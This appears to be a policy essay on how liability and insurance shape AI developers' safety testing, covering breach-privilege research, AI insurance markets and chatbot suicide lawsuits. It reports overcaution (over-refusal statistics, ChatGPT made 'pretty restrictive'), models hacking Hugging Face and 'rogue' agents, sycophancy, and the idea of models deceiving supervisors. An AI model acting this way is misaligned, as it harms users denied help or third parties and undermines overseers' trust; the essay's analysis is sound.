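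*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Of the 23 lawyers who answered questions about how they handled hacks, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Several blamed recent court decisions, especially one from 2020 about a breach at the bank Capital One, which made them doubt they could keep such reports confidential. One lawyer estimated that three-quarters of cases had produced a written report before that decision, and that at least three-quarters now produced none. An investigator said lawyers rarely asked for a formal report (in fewer than 5% of cases) because it would have to document all the client's mistakes.

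When investigators did write reports, lawyers went through the wording. A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days about whether to say that a server was vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If a report listed nine improvements and the client made only three, a victim of the next hack could cite the other six against the client.

According to the investigators, companies learned less because of this secrecy. Months later, they had no record to check their progress against, and people who had heard the advice in a meeting might have left. Technical staff had no outside report to show managers when they asked for money to fix a problem. Some advice, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, was impossible to give orally. Lawyers also sometimes preferred to bring in new investigators, because a court was more likely to treat a new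 firm's work as legal assistance. The new investigators then had to learn the company's network in the middle of an emergency.

Other companies learned less too. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion study based on the same interviews, reports that one of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. Some insurers complained that they couldn't tell which defences worked. Lawyers were also more willing to order a report if the company had been well protected when it was hacked, so the companies that most needed to learn from a hack were the least likely to have a written report.

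The interviews can't show how common these practices are across the country, or whether they led to more hacks. The people interviewed also had interests to defend. Investigators sell the services they recommend, and many lawyers insisted that oral advice worked perfectly well. One hint that lawsuits cause the secrecy comes from Daniel Woods, who told The Stack, a technology news site, that the extreme approach is much less common in Britain, where litigation over hacks matters less.

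The same study contains evidence against the stronger claim that liability stops companies from looking for risks. Before a hack, companies often pay outsiders to search their systems for weaknesses, and lawyers can rarely keep the results confidential. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought the danger of deterring such tests was "more theoretical rather than real", because the value of preventing a hack far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would use the results. Companies still ran the tests, although lawyers softened the findings, and one lawyer who received a terrible assessment told the testers to leave it as a draft.

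This is only partly reassuring about AI. A company that tests its own network is protecting itself from hackers. If an AI model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the damage falls on strangers, so the developer has less reason of its own to accept the legal risk of testing. Its engineers may still want to know how good the model is at hacking, since that skill is useful to customers. They have less commercial reason to find out whether the model would deceive its supervisors, although the company might worry that a deceptive model could harm its own systems.

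Schwarcz and Wolff predict, based on experience with hacking rather than evidence from AI companies, that greater liability for AI companies would have a similar effect, with insurers bringing in lawyers to protect information without making the systems much safer. For hacking, Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigations confidential while requiring companies to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write frankly, and victims and regulators would still get the facts. A similar arrangement for AI would have to cover tests that companies run before any accident, because a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no incident to investigate.

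### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits also force companies to reveal things they would rather keep private. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, whose 2022 article Ramakrishnan cites, argue that negligence suits are particularly effective at this. Victims who must prove carelessness have to find out which precautions the company considered, what its staff said about them and why it rejected them. Under strict liability, they could win without that information. Ramakrishnan also cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found evidence that private lawsuits have directly helped to start car recalls. To show that a design was too risky, plaintiffs usually have to hire an engineer to examine it, and the engineer may find a defect that affects every car of that model.

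A trial can bring hidden facts to light only after an injured person sues, but a company's lawyers can advise against a test as soon as they can imagine a lawsuit. Liability for a catastrophe that has never occurred can therefore discourage research for years before any trial. Even after an injury, the facts may stay hidden. Woods and colleagues note that few hacks lead to lawsuits, and that many of those lawsuits settle before the two sides exchange documents.

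Lawsuits over smaller harms can still provide evidence about how developers handle larger risks. The suits over chatbots and suicide concern individual deaths, but several complaints also allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. One complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board despite knowing that testing had been cut short. If documents confirmed these allegations, they would show how the companies treat safety testing in general, including tests for dangers unrelated to suicide.

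Ramakrishnan also sees the complaints as a sign that victims will look for evidence of carelessness even if the law doesn't require it, because such evidence tends to increase damages. This reasonably answers the fear that his malfunction doctrine would leave plaintiffs with no reason to investigate. But the threat of higher damages also gives companies a reason not to create such evidence, so courts can't easily strengthen one incentive without strengthening the other.

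### Tests that a company expects to pass

Courts can also discourage ignorance by treating a failure to test as careless, as in the last row of the table. Wagner cites two Californian decisions that interpreted state-of-the-art testing broadly. One included long-term animal studies of a medical device, and the other included follow-up studies after customers complained of toxic shock from tampons. An AI developer that ignored repeated reports of dangerous behaviour would have trouble defending itself in such a court. A developer that skipped a test for something that had never happened would have a stronger defence, because the victims would first have to persuade the jury that a reasonable company would have run the test.

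A company that tests for risks can use its diligence as a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that thorough documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers, and cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good governance records could have this effect. OpenAI cited its testing in its defence when it answered the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

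But a test the model passes makes a far better defence than one it fails. Liability may therefore influence which tests a developer runs more than how many. A developer could run many well-known tests it expects its model to pass, publish the scores, and avoid an open-ended search for new dangers. It would then look diligent to a jury while learning little about the risks that experts dispute. If it did search, it might discuss the worst findings only in meetings. The breach lawyers were similarly selective, asking for written reports mainly from the companies with the best security.

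The evidence from hacking suggests that developers are more likely to avoid informative safety tests than to refuse to test at all. This would also be harder to correct, because a court can see that a developer has no safety tests but may not notice that it has avoided the informative ones. A legislature could penalise developers that fail to investigate, as Ramakrishnan suggests, but it would have to define an adequate investigation of dangers that nobody yet understands.

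### Do AI companies behave this way?

There is little direct evidence that liability discourages AI developers from looking for risks. Neither Ramakrishnan nor Schwarcz and Wolff document a case in which an AI company dropped a safety test or buried a result on legal advice. They argue from the companies' incentives and from what happened in other industries. The plaintiffs suing over GPT-4o blame the shortened testing on the race against Google, a commercial motive. Plaintiffs file complaints before the two sides exchange documents in discovery, so these allegations don't show what discovery will reveal about AI companies.

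Some of what developers have published counts against the simplest version of the theory that liability discourages them from looking for risks. In June 2026, about ten months after the suit over the teenager's suicide, OpenAI reported that a model could help novices create biological threats. Anthropic announced that the hacking model it held back in April 2026 had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If either model later contributed to an attack, the victims' lawyers would quote the company's statement to show that it had foreseen the danger.

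Both companies had other reasons to speak, however. Anthropic's announcement helped explain why it was holding the model back and advertised how capable the model was. California and New York now require frontier developers to have safety protocols for catastrophic risks, so a developer that said nothing about those risks could get into trouble under these laws. The disclosures show that the threat of lawsuits hasn't silenced the companies. Finding out whether it has made them more selective about what they test and publish would require comparing their published results with their internal ones and asking their safety researchers which tests lawyers had advised against.

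## Will insurers turn liability into safety?

An insurer that promises to pay an AI developer's damages risks its own money, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous the developer's models are. If it charges careless developers higher premiums, taking care saves them money now, even if a lawsuit over a catastrophe is years away and their managers think the danger is imaginary. The insurer can also inspect its clients and refuse to cover those that lack certain safeguards.

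Insurers have worked this way before. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give the example of the Philadelphia fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. American car insurers set up an institute in 1959 that went on to rate cars for crashworthiness and lobby for airbags. (All three writers have worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, a start-up that sells AI insurance.)

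But insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of losing a $100 million lawsuit, and a $2 million safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the developer $5 million in expected damages, so the developer buys it. With full insurance, the developer still buys it if that cuts the premium by $5 million. But if the premium depends only on revenue, the safeguard saves the developer nothing, so the developer doesn't buy it.

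The insurer needs records of similar losses to set the right premium. Before it can offer the discount, it also needs evidence that the safeguard works and that the developer installed it properly. Insurance also has to be backed by liability. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

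### What cyber insurers could not see

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to struggle with all of this, because cyber insurers did. For years American companies had to report breaches of personal data but few other attacks, and most kept quiet about the rest to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers therefore covered data breaches first, because they had some figures on them. As insurers broadened their policies, attackers changed tactics. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge of claims over ransomware, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many clients' premiums.

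Insurers also had trouble telling careful clients from careless ones. They usually relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its files but often not how well. An insurer that insisted on a proper inspection risked losing the client to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and companies that spent more on security often got no discount. Because the lawyers were secretive after hacks, insurers also had little evidence about which safeguards worked.

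Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers did more to limit their clients' liability than to reduce risk. Because an insurer pays for lost lawsuits and not for harm as such, it has the same choice between safeguards and paperwork as the developer in the earlier examples. Trout's much more hopeful article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. He recommends clearer and stricter liability, which would leave less to dispute in court.

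Trout answers Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026). He says cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some required safeguards, such as a second proof of identity besides a password. They have also generally made money. In 2017, the year of two enormous cyberattacks, their losses came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout blames the later surge in claims on the pandemic, when people working from home were easier to hack, but that can't be the whole explanation if the surge began in 2019.

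Profits aren't evidence that insurers made any client safer, since insurers can profit just by charging enough overall. Trout accepts that crude premiums do little to reward care, but points out that they still discourage activity, because a developer that deploys its models more widely pays more. This would be useful in an industry racing to release products. But revenue is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, since a developer's most dangerous model may be one it uses only internally.

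### Exclusions and small policies

Insurers eventually removed hacking from many ordinary business policies and sold cover for it separately, and they may be starting to do the same with AI. In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper sponsored by Fathom. This is a share of requests, not of policies. The insurer AIG, for instance, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

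Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies has been available since January 2026. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that by October brokers were urging businesses to check whether they still had cover. One insurer's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* (Law360) reports that some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies.

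These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, hopes they will demand better safety standards so that they can get cover again. That could happen, but a blanket exclusion doesn't reward safety, because careful companies lose cover along with careless ones.

A few specialist insurers do reward care. AIUC covers a client for up to $50 million if the client's product meets AIUC's own safety standard, and outside testers check the product every quarter. The German reinsurer Munich Re agrees an error rate with the client and pays if the model does worse. Both insurers base their policies on something they can measure, but the policies are for companies that sell or use particular AI products.

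Frontier developers have much less insurance than they might need. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks in October 2025. An insurer with $300 million at stake has little reason to insist on expensive precautions against the $10 billion grid attack. The $20 million monitoring system that halves a 1% risk of that attack would save the insurer only $1.5 million in expected payments.

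Anthropic warned in its 2026 IPO filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company also disclosed that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it is hardly an independent check on its owner.

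Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop. They may well be right about everyday errors, but the market alone seems less likely to produce multibillion-dollar policies for catastrophes.

### How insurers inspect nuclear plants

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance and made clear who would pay for an accident. As CSIS describes the scheme, the operator's own insurance pays first. If that runs out, all operators contribute to a shared fund after the accident, and the federal government backs both. *Catastrophic Liability* adds that the Act caps liability at the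 maximum insurance available to the industry.

A pool called American Nuclear Insurers provides the liability cover. Its engineers inspect the plants, and it adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants with worse ratings. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal nuclear regulator's findings and with an industry safety index that is normally private. So nuclear insurers can apparently tell safer customers from riskier ones, which cyber insurers mostly couldn't do.

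Some nuclear operators buy policies from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

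Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster is a 1981 study that inferred accident risk from nuclear insurance premiums. The premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the leading government study had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But insurers tend to charge extra when they are unsure, so their higher risk estimate may partly reflect caution rather than better knowledge.

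How much the insurers improved plant safety is less certain. Trout credits them with part of the more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents, but the federal regulator also supervised the plants. The insurers also limited their exposure, and the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has not risen substantially since 1957.

CSIS points out that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator. By contrast, thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same AI model, so one defect could harm all of them at once. Insurers normally rely on most clients not having accidents in the same year. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". In a similar dispute, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with about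 $1.4 billion at stake.

### Making developers buy cover

Weil proposes compulsory insurance whose minimum amount rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments might require developers to show that they could pay damages "commensurate with the potential harms of their systems". A developer whose new model could attack a power grid would then have to find an insurer, or prove that it could pay, before anyone was hurt. But under Weil's rule the developer would save money by not discovering what its model could do, so someone else should run the tests that determine how much cover it needs.

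Trout would limit the insurance requirement to a few leading developers and to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and a captive insurer, which the developer itself owns, would not count. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers form a pool if they refused.

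The table shows how much insurance cover it would take to change the behaviour of Ramakrishnan's developer, which has $5 billion in assets and whose three safety regimes leave a 1%, 0.5% or 0.1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. It assumes strict liability and an insurer that knows these chances and charges exactly what it expects to pay. The figures are the developer's total cost in millions of dollars, with the cheapest choice in bold.

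| Insurance cover | Basic regime | Advanced regime | Comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **60** | 75 | 205 |
| $2 billion | **80** | 85 | 207 |
| $20 billion | 260 | **175** | 225 |
| $40 billion | 460 | 275 | **245** |

With $2 billion of cover, the developer narrowly prefers the basic regime. It would switch to the advanced one if the insurer charged twice its expected losses, as a cautious insurer might. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover commercially, which is enough to make the advanced regime worthwhile but not the comprehensive one. If the insurer can't tell the regimes apart and charges the same for each, the developer chooses the basic regime however much cover it has to buy.

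A mutual might be better at telling them apart, because it could borrow engineers from the developers that own it. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Its members would pay for each other's disasters, so they would have a reason to complain about a reckless rival. But if they all thought the danger was small, they would also have a reason to keep the standards cheap to meet.

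Compulsory insurance has one clear advantage over requiring developers to hire auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that auditors have an incentive to be lenient with the companies that choose and pay them. Insurers also want to keep their clients, but they lose their own money if they approve a dangerous model.

### Which AI harms can insurers reduce?

Insurance is most likely to improve safety where accidents are frequent, visible and separate from one another. Crashes of self-driving cars fit this description, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to model them well. Insurance could plausibly also reduce errors such as a customer-service chatbot quoting wrong prices, because an insurer can test the chatbot cheaply and compare it with others.

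AI-assisted hacking is harder to insure. If nobody finds out that the attacker used AI, the loss isn't recorded as an AI loss. Attackers also adapt to new defences, and a widely used model could help many of them at once.

Unprecedented catastrophes are the hardest case for insurers because there are no past losses to study, nobody has shown which safeguards would prevent them, and the damage could exceed the most an insurer can cover. Trout still thinks insurers could help most with catastrophes, because developers neglect them and an insurer with billions at stake would have to study them. He argues that insurers generally price a catastrophe well if they know they are covering it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised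 their prices sharply.

Insurers already know about the dangers that AI experts dispute, so they are more likely to exclude them than to overlook them. If the law required insurers to cover these dangers, they would still have to choose a price. For a $2 billion policy against the grid attack, the worried experts' estimate of 1% implies a fair premium of $20 million a year, while the reassuring estimate of one in a million implies $2,000. At the rates insurers quoted to Trout, the policy would cost $120 million to $200 million, far more than even the 1% estimate would justify. Such a price mostly reflects the insurer's uncertainty, so a developer that halved the danger might not get a lower premium.

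Insurers could reduce risk through conditions of cover even if they had to guess the premium. An insurer doesn't need to know the exact chance of an attack to require a developer to protect its model weights from theft or give electricity companies early access to a new model. The Californian insurer that told anaesthetists in 1975 to stay in the room was enforcing a similarly simple precaution.

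If a danger has no known safeguard, an insurer can only accept the risk or refuse it. If cover is compulsory and every insurer refuses, the developer can't legally release the model. That would be the right result for some models, but insurers would probably refuse too often, because they would pay for a catastrophe but get almost none of the model's benefits.

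## How have AI companies responded to being sued?

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. Her suit started a wave of others, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Chatbot injuries are very different from speculative catastrophic harms, but these suits are the first chance to see how AI developers respond when sued over physical harm.

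### From Garcia to 33 coordinated suits

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case on free-speech grounds. According to AEI, an American think tank, the motion relied on many earlier decisions rejecting negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of the case proceed. Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech at that stage, according to the Free Speech Center. She also allowed claims against Google over its alleged role in developing the technology. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not "ideas or expressions" within it, according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Conway had to assume that Garcia's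 allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

The law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would bring more suits, but warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope (Goldman, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). In January 2026, before any jury had tested the claims, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and in four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). A settlement can compensate a family, but it doesn't establish how much care the law requires of other developers.

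Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because the company had also struggled to earn revenue. A family that sues a bankrupt company today may have to share what is left with its other creditors, so the families who sued early benefited from having Google as a defendant too.

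The best-known case against OpenAI began in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims included negligence and strict liability for a defective design and a failure to warn, according to MLex's *OpenAI* case summary. In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI cited its safety testing and said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken the terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission.

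At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If that argument succeeds, the product liability claims would fail but the negligence claims would remain. This would lower OpenAI's legal exposure without making ChatGPT safer.

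### What the companies changed

The table lists the main changes that Character.AI and OpenAI made for users at risk and classifies each by the response to legal risk it most resembles.

| Date | Change | What else was happening | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter settings for minors, a notice after an hour's use and a revised disclaimer | Garcia sues the same day | Precaution, with some legal protection |
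| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Families in Texas had sued days earlier | Precaution |
| March 2025 | Character.AI offers parents weekly summaries of a child's use | The first suits continue | Weak precaution |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o too flattering | Users complain | Precaution |
| August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take breaks | The Raines sue three weeks later | Weak precaution |
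| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines had sued a month earlier, and regulators and senators are investigating chatbots | Precaution that depends on parents |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains its main model for conversations about suicide | More families are preparing suits | Precaution |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Regulators are asking questions, and senators have proposed a ban | Withdrawal |
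| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages and restricting content for likely minors | A Californian chatbot law has just taken effect | Precaution and partial withdrawal |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A court had coordinated the suits two weeks earlier | Withdrawal |

Disclaimers are the cheapest of these measures. A teenager who has become attached to a chatbot probably already knows that it isn't a person, so another reminder may do little for him, but the company can show it to a jury. Disclaimers are harmful mainly when a company uses them as a substitute for a more effective measure. Similarly, in the Raine case, OpenAI's terms of use had not kept Adam off ChatGPT, but they gave the company an argument after he died.

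OpenAI's retraining of its main model has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI tested the new version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and judged 91% of its responses acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. This is a substantial improvement if the test is good. But OpenAI designed the test and chose what counted as acceptable, and the figures measure the model's responses, not what happened to users.

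Parental controls help only if parents see a reason to use them. Focal News reports the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his father said the family had felt he was "totally safe". According to the lawsuit, Mathias told ChatGPT that he was thinking of suicide, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If that is right, the changes OpenAI had made by then did not protect him, though we can't tell from one death whether they protected others.

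Character.AI went furthest by banning open-ended chat for minors. The ban removed the feature at the centre of the lawsuits, and with it any enjoyment or comfort other teenagers got from it. Whether this was caution or defence depends on how many teenage users were in danger, and on how many got around the ban by lying about their age or moving to a less careful competitor. Counting the young users who remain on Character.AI would not show either number.

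The chatbot suits give little reason to fear that a company will hide what it knows when it is sued. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people a week. The figure helps plaintiffs show that OpenAI could foresee the danger, but OpenAI published it alongside the improved test results, so the disclosure also served its defence.

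### Why the dates don't settle the cause

Character.AI announced new safeguards on the day Garcia sued, and OpenAI published a post about users in distress on the day the Raines sued. The timing doesn't show that liability prompted either response, because both suits also brought bad publicity. The New York Times published Adam Raine's story on the day his parents filed their complaint, so a company that cared only about its reputation would have reacted on the same date.

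Other pressures soon followed. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded information about chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI. Five days later, on the same day that a Senate committee heard from bereaved parents, OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages. In October California enacted a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Any of these pressures might have produced the changes of that autumn.

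When Character.AI explained its ban on open-ended chat, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits. This is evidence against liability as the main cause, but it is weak because a company being sued has good reason not to say that the lawsuit made it fix its product.

OpenAI had also made some changes before any family sued it over a death. It withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of its release, after users complained and mocked it online. Staff may have been embarrassed, or may have thought the model was bad and taken enough pride in their work to withdraw it. Lawyers could have foreseen suits even then, since Garcia's was already under way, but those motives are simpler explanations for such a quick reversal.

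Conway's ruling of May 2025 helps separate the effects of liability from those of publicity. Garcia's suit had already been public for seven months, so the ruling should have changed companies' legal exposure more than their reputations. The only change in the table from the three months after the ruling is OpenAI's reminders to take breaks. That May, Google, a defendant in the case, told parents it would open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13, with parental supervision. This suggests that public attention mattered more than legal risk. But there are only a few events to compare, and both companies might have expected the ruling or needed longer to respond.

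The lawsuits also partly caused the other pressures on AI companies. Garcia (2025) testified at the Senate hearing, and the exhibits to her written testimony included her amended complaint and Character.AI's motion to dismiss it. Without her suit, senators would have had less material and might not have held the hearing. So even if pressure from politicians led a company to add a particular safeguard, tort law may have contributed.

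The cause of a company's changes is easier to identify when a settlement requires them. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to sweeping limits on how minors use its social networks. Two months later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June, and their complaints resemble many of the claims against Meta. The suits could end in a similar agreement, which would show that governments can use lawsuits to impose safeguards, but not that the threat of damages makes companies adopt them voluntarily.

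### Are refusals the AI version of defensive medicine?

Some AI models refuse harmless requests on legally risky subjects, much as some doctors avoid risky patients. If liability were the main reason for these refusals, they should have increased as lawsuits became more common.

The available measurements suggest that AI models refused fewer harmless requests as their developers' legal exposure grew. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) includes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. In 2023, a year before Garcia sued, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright and OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6%. Anthropic said in March 2024 that its Claude 3 models refused harmless requests much less often than their predecessors, and in 2025 it reported refusal rates below 0.5% for new models on its own set of harmless requests. Anthropic's requests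 were harder to mistake for dangerous ones than those in *XSTest*, so the percentages aren't comparable, but developers were clearly trying to reduce refusals.

Unwanted refusals are partly a technical problem. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared many models and found that those that refused a larger share of dangerous requests generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. A developer that makes its model more cautious may therefore get unwanted refusals even if no lawyer asked for them. Better training can weaken this correlation, and developers have a commercial reason to work on it.

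Developers could still be acting defensively on the subjects that lead to lawsuits without this showing in average refusal rates. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He admitted that this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems, and said the company would relax the restrictions. This is the clearest example of a developer restricting a chatbot after a suit in a way that made it worse for other users. But Altman said the reason was concern for vulnerable people, and OpenAI also had reason to fear publicity and regulators, as it did when it introduced parental controls.

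Medicine may be the next subject where this happens. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. A developer could respond by making its model always tell users that a doctor must supervise any such change, which would block little of value. It could also make the model refuse every question about doses. Researchers could tell the two responses apart by asking the model the same ordinary medical questions before and after the suit.

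Liability doesn't consistently push developers toward refusal, because they could be sued for refusing too. The Raines' amended complaint alleges that OpenAI once told its models to decline conversations about self-harm, and in 2024 told them to keep talking instead. The family says this weakened the safeguards. But a chatbot that abruptly ends the conversation might leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, and another family could sue over that. Surgeons face a similar problem in Frakes's account of malpractice, since they can be sued for doing too much or too little.

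### Has anyone sued over catastrophic risk?

The private suits against OpenAI mostly concern what chatbots said to individual users. The suits that the eight attorneys general filed in October 2026 come closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states also complain about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the July 2026 incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

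These claims could make developers supervise their internal agents more closely, which would be a real precaution against a larger accident. But the states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. A company can reduce its risk of facing that charge by making its products safer or by promising less. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints also criticise OpenAI for not keeping a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Holding a company to such a pledge discourages empty promises, but its competitors may decide to make no pledges at all.

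The use of OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face also supports the worry that disclosure creates evidence for plaintiffs, but it doesn't show that OpenAI now discloses less. A vaguer report on the next similar incident would be better evidence of that, provided that other sources describe the incident in enough detail to check the report against them.

Developers wrote their policies on catastrophic risk before all these lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, so the suits can't explain them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind a similar framework in May 2024. Each sets out dangerous abilities to test for and safeguards to add if a model has them. The companies justified these policies by the danger itself. Governments were also pressing them for voluntary commitments at the time, and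 many of their researchers had worried about catastrophe for years.

The possibility of future liability might still have played a part. Anthropic came close to saying so in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California bill. It asked legislators to cut back the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred. If a catastrophe did happen, it wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that this would give companies a reason to write good plans. This is the standard argument for negligence liability, though Anthropic was asking for less regulation in exchange.

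Securities filings are less informative. Microsoft's annual reports list legal liability, regulatory action and damage to its reputation among the possible results of failures in its AI systems. Such warnings, like the one about insurance in Anthropic's IPO filing, show that lawyers have considered the risk, but not whether the company added safeguards because of it. Companies include them partly so that shareholders can't later sue for being misled.

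### What the companies asked legislators for

Companies can also respond to the threat of lawsuits by trying to change the law. SB 1047 would have held large developers liable for catastrophic harms their models caused, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, focused on disclosure instead.

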